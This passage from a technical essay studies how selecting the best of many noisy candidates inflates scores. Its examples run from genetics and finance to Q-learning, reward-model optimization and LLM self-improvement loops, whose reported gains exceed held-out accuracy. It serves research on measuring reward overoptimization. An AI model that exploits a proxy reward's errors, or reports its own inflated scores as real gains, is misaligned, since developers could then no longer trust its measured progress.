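| Trials factor at 5σ | nearly 1,000 | 700 |

The eigenvalue methods estimate the trials factor reasonably well when ρ = 0.1. When ρ = 0.5, the trials factor nearly doubles between 4σ and 5σ, so a formula that ignores the threshold can't match both values. Neither method comes close to the number that matches the expected maximum.

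Small differences between the formulas can also change a conclusion. In Cinar and Viechtbauer's example of a gene with 23 variants, Nyholt's method gives 20 effective tests and Li and Ji's gives 15. The corrected p-values are 0.060 and 0.045, on opposite sides of the usual 5% threshold. Simulating the correlated tests gives a p-value of 0.052. Cinar and Viechtbauer also simulated 30,910 genes with no real associations. Li and Ji's correction had the intended 5% error rate on average, but a much higher rate for some genes.

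Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, measured the effective number of independent tests directly. They took genetic data from about 3,000 people, labelled a random half of them as patients, tested 359,491 variants and recorded the smallest p-values. After 10,000 repetitions, the 5th percentile of the smallest p-value corresponded to 227,838 independent tests. An eigenvalue formula that works well for detecting population structure gave only 33,279.

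The geneticists then estimated the effective number for testing every variant in the genome. They recalculated it for random subsets of the variants, fitted a curve that levels off, and extrapolated to about 693,000. A developer could do the same for a continuous action space by computing the effective number for larger and larger samples of actions and checking whether it levels off. But the geneticists' data reached only about a third of the extrapolated total, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. A developer would also need a null distribution for the errors.

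### Testing whether one number is enough

If a search behaves like N independent tests, its smallest p-value has a Beta(1, N) distribution, so it exceeds p with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Dudbridge and Gusnanto fitted a more general Beta distribution and estimated the first parameter at 0.97, close to the required 1. In *Independent test assessment using the extreme value distribution theory*, a single value of N, 947,109, fitted the smallest p-values from scans of 6.5 million variants very well.

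It doesn't always work. *Estimation of a significance threshold for epigenome‐wide association studies* reports that the 5% point and the Beta fit gave different effective numbers. In one dataset the 5% point was almost ten times smaller than Bonferroni's threshold, as if the researchers had run nearly ten times as many tests as they did. Bonferroni's bound rules this out when each p-value is valid, so the individual p-values were probably too small. The same would happen if a developer assumed Gaussian errors for a reward model whose errors had a heavier tail.

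The number of retrained copies would also limit an eigenvalue count for a reward model. Ten copies give at most nine eigenvalues above zero, and each adds less than 2 to Li and Ji's count, so the count would be below 18 even for a million unrelated responses.

### When dependence stops mattering

The extremal index, usually written θ, describes dependence at very high levels. If n errors in a long sequence all have the distribution F, their maximum stays below a high level u with probability about F(u)^(θn). The effective number of trials is then θn, and errors above the level come in clusters with an average size of 1/θ. For example, if each error is the larger of two neighbouring independent draws, every very large draw appears twice, and θ is 1/2.

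For many Gaussian sequences, θ is 1 even when neighbouring errors are strongly correlated. Suppose the correlation between neighbours is 0.9. If one error is exactly 3σ, the next averages 2.7σ with a standard deviation of 0.44σ, so it exceeds 3σ about 25% of the time. If the first is 10σ, the next averages 9σ and exceeds 10σ about 1% of the time. The gap grows with the level while the standard deviation stays the same, so errors above a high enough level almost always occur alone. Simeon Berman proved in 1964 that θ = 1 if the correlation between errors k steps apart falls to zero faster than 1/ln k.

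This result has little practical use at 3σ or 4σ, where large errors still cluster. It also assumes a fixed grid spacing. On a continuous line, a finer grid brings the correlation between neighbours closer to 1 and raises the level at which large errors stop clustering, so counting upcrossings is still the better method.

Heavy tails can keep θ below 1 at every level. If each error is the sum of two neighbouring heavy-tailed shocks, a very large shock dominates both sums that contain it, and θ is again 1/2. A reward model might have errors like this if it vastly overrated some phrase and so overrated every response containing it. Counting those responses separately would overstate the number of chances to find a large error, though one such response would be enough to mislead the search.

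### Haircuts for trading strategies

Financial analysts often backtest a trading strategy, meaning they test it on past prices. They summarize the result with the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Someone who tries many strategies and reports the best will overstate how good it is, so a common rule of thumb is to cut the reported ratio by 50%.

Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, calculate the haircut, the percentage cut to a Sharpe ratio, from the number of strategies tried, N. They convert the Sharpe ratio into a p-value, p, and apply the Šidák correction, which replaces p with 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. They then find the Sharpe ratio that would have this larger p-value in a single test. Over 20 years of monthly returns, an annual ratio of 0.75 has a p-value of 0.0008. With 200 independent trials, the p-value rises to 0.15 and the ratio falls to 0.32,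 a haircut of about 60%. In their fuller calculations, which allow for correlated strategies, the haircut is nearly always more than half for ratios below 0.4 and at most a quarter for ratios above 1.0.

The reduced ratio measures how surprising the backtest is, so it is very sensitive to N and does not estimate the strategy's true ratio. With 2,000 trials instead of 200, the haircut would reduce the ratio of 0.75 to about 0.06. Subtracting a similar haircut from a reward model's score would confuse the two corrections that depend on N.

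The deflated Sharpe ratio is closer to a correction for inflation. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects for both the number of trials and non-normal returns. It compares the observed ratio with the highest one expected from N worthless strategies. Over 20 years, a worthless strategy's annual ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the best of 200 independent ones averages 2.75 × 0.22, or about 0.61. The observed 0.75 is only 0.6 standard deviations above that. With 2,000 trials, the benchmark would rise only to about 0.77.

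The weak point in both methods is N, the number of tests. Harvey and Liu cite at least 316 published factors that researchers have used to explain stock returns, but thousands more may have gone unpublished, so they call N a matter of judgment. Holding back some data doesn't fully solve the problem, because a researcher whose strategy fails on the held-back data can revise it and try again.

### Q-learning passes its errors back

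Adaptive searches can also build on their own inflated estimates. In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, an agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. It moves each estimate towards

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The maximum tends to select an overrated action, and the update passes the inflated value back to the earlier situation.

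Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz analysed this effect in 1993. If n actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, a single update is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With ten actions and γ = 0.99, that is 0.81ε.

Further updates increase the bias. If similar errors arise in every situation, the average bias b settles where b = γ(b + ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)), so b = 81ε in this example. No effective number of trials can account for a bias this large, because the maximum of any number of independent errors between −ε and ε is at most ε. The total bias depends on how many times the agent reuses its own estimates, as well as on the number of trials in each update.

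Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) uses two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to value it. As in sample splitting, the second set's estimate of the chosen action's value is unbiased if its errors average zero and are independent of the first set's errors. The method can still underestimate the value of the best action, because it sometimes chooses a worse one.

With continuous actions, the agent can't compare every option. Many methods train a second network, called an actor, to propose actions with high estimated values. The algorithm then has no explicit n, and the inflation depends on how well the actor searches. TD3, which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates, which reduces overestimation without requiring a count of actions.

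In other methods, n is known for each update. EMaQ, introduced by Seyed Kamyar Ghasemipour and colleagues in 2021, learns from recorded behaviour. It draws N actions from a model of that behaviour and takes the highest estimated value among them. With N = 1 it evaluates the recorded behaviour, and a larger N makes the search more aggressive. Each update is therefore a best-of-N search, although bias can still build up across updates.

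### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

A formula for the expected maximum can allow for some adaptivity. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) gives one for K fixed models scored on the same growing set of test items. It holds even if the evaluator uses the scores to decide when to stop testing. But it assumes that the K models exist from the start, whereas many searches use early scores to create later candidates.

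*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies such a search. In each generation, a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions, scores them on a small set of test items, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The search usually runs for 20 generations on the same items. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items. The scoring errors come from having few test items, so they are better understood than a reward model's errors.

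For one generation, their model is close to the Gaussian one used for best-of-n. Errors shared by all four candidates cancel when the candidates are compared, leaving a best-of-4 search over the remaining errors. Accepting a candidate only when it scores better than the current version adds further bias. Suppose a single candidate is truly worse than the current version by e, and the measured difference has a standard error of e. If the candidate is accepted, it is overrated by 1.53e on average, about as much as the best of ten equally good candidates.

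The table compares the predicted and measured overstatement of accepted gains, in percentage points. The last column shows how much the current version's score was inflated in generations 11 to 20, relative to any initial difference between the two sets of items.

| Test items | First generation: predicted / measured | Later, against a selected version: predicted / measured | Inflation in late generations |
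|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 / 9.1 | 9.7 / 5.2 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.8 / 3.2 | 3.7 / 1.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 0.5 | 1.7 |

The first-generation predictions are accurate on average, though off by several points in some settings. Later gains are overstated by about half as much as the model predicts for fresh test items. Hu and Tang suggest that a version that won partly by luck is hard for its successors to beat, an effect they call lock-in. Multiplying the first generation's overstatement by the number of accepted changes would therefore exaggerate the total, while treating each generation as a new search would miss the inflation already present.

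In a preregistered study with four combinations of model and task, the final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256 items. More test items also increased the real gains on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K.

None of the stricter acceptance rules improved the final result on average, even though such rules can reduce false gains. With 16 items, a Bayesian rule calibrated on earlier runs finished 2.1 points below a rule that kept whatever scored better, and choosing a winner on half the items and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear. Requiring a significant improvement at the 5% level lowered TREC scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models tested, because it rejected too many real improvements.

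Hu and Tang also applied their formula to two existing prompt optimizers, using the number of candidate programs as the trial count. GEPA creates new programs from earlier ones that scored well. When GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. MIPROv2 searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions, and in one case its overstatement was 5.5 points against a predicted 9.0. An error of a factor of two is tolerable in a rough forecast of inflation, but it makes an effective number of trials nearly meaningless, because doubling the expected maximum of independent Gaussian errors means going from 100 draws to about two million.

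### What a training run would have to log

The number of training steps doesn't provide a trial count, and neither does the KL divergence, much of which comes from changes that don't affect the reward. Information bounds do cover adaptive choices, but a developer would have to know how much the run's choices depended on the errors. To estimate an effective number, the developer would need to save

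- every candidate's proxy reward for a sample of prompts, including rejected candidates, with the checkpoint that produced it;
- scores for the same responses from several retrained reward models, to estimate the width of the errors and their correlations;
- every decision based on the scores, such as which checkpoint, reward model or training settings to keep, and when to stop;
- gold labels for responses from several checkpoints, from judges whose ratings never influence training.

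Only the gold labels measure the full inflation. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 test items, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. An error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take several hundred items.

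The developer could then divide the inflation at each checkpoint by the error width and find the N for which m(N), the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, equals the quotient. This estimate of N would be imprecise. An inflation of 3.0 widths, known to within 0.1, corresponds to about 320 to 620 trials, and uncertainty about the width would widen that range.

To test whether N is useful, the developer could estimate it at one checkpoint, use it to predict how many of the selected responses have errors above 4 widths, and check the prediction against gold labels. Repeating the test at a later checkpoint would show whether N grows steadily enough to extrapolate. If N = 400 fits the average inflation but fitting the frequency of large errors requires N = 4,000, the developer should report the measured inflation and that frequency separately.
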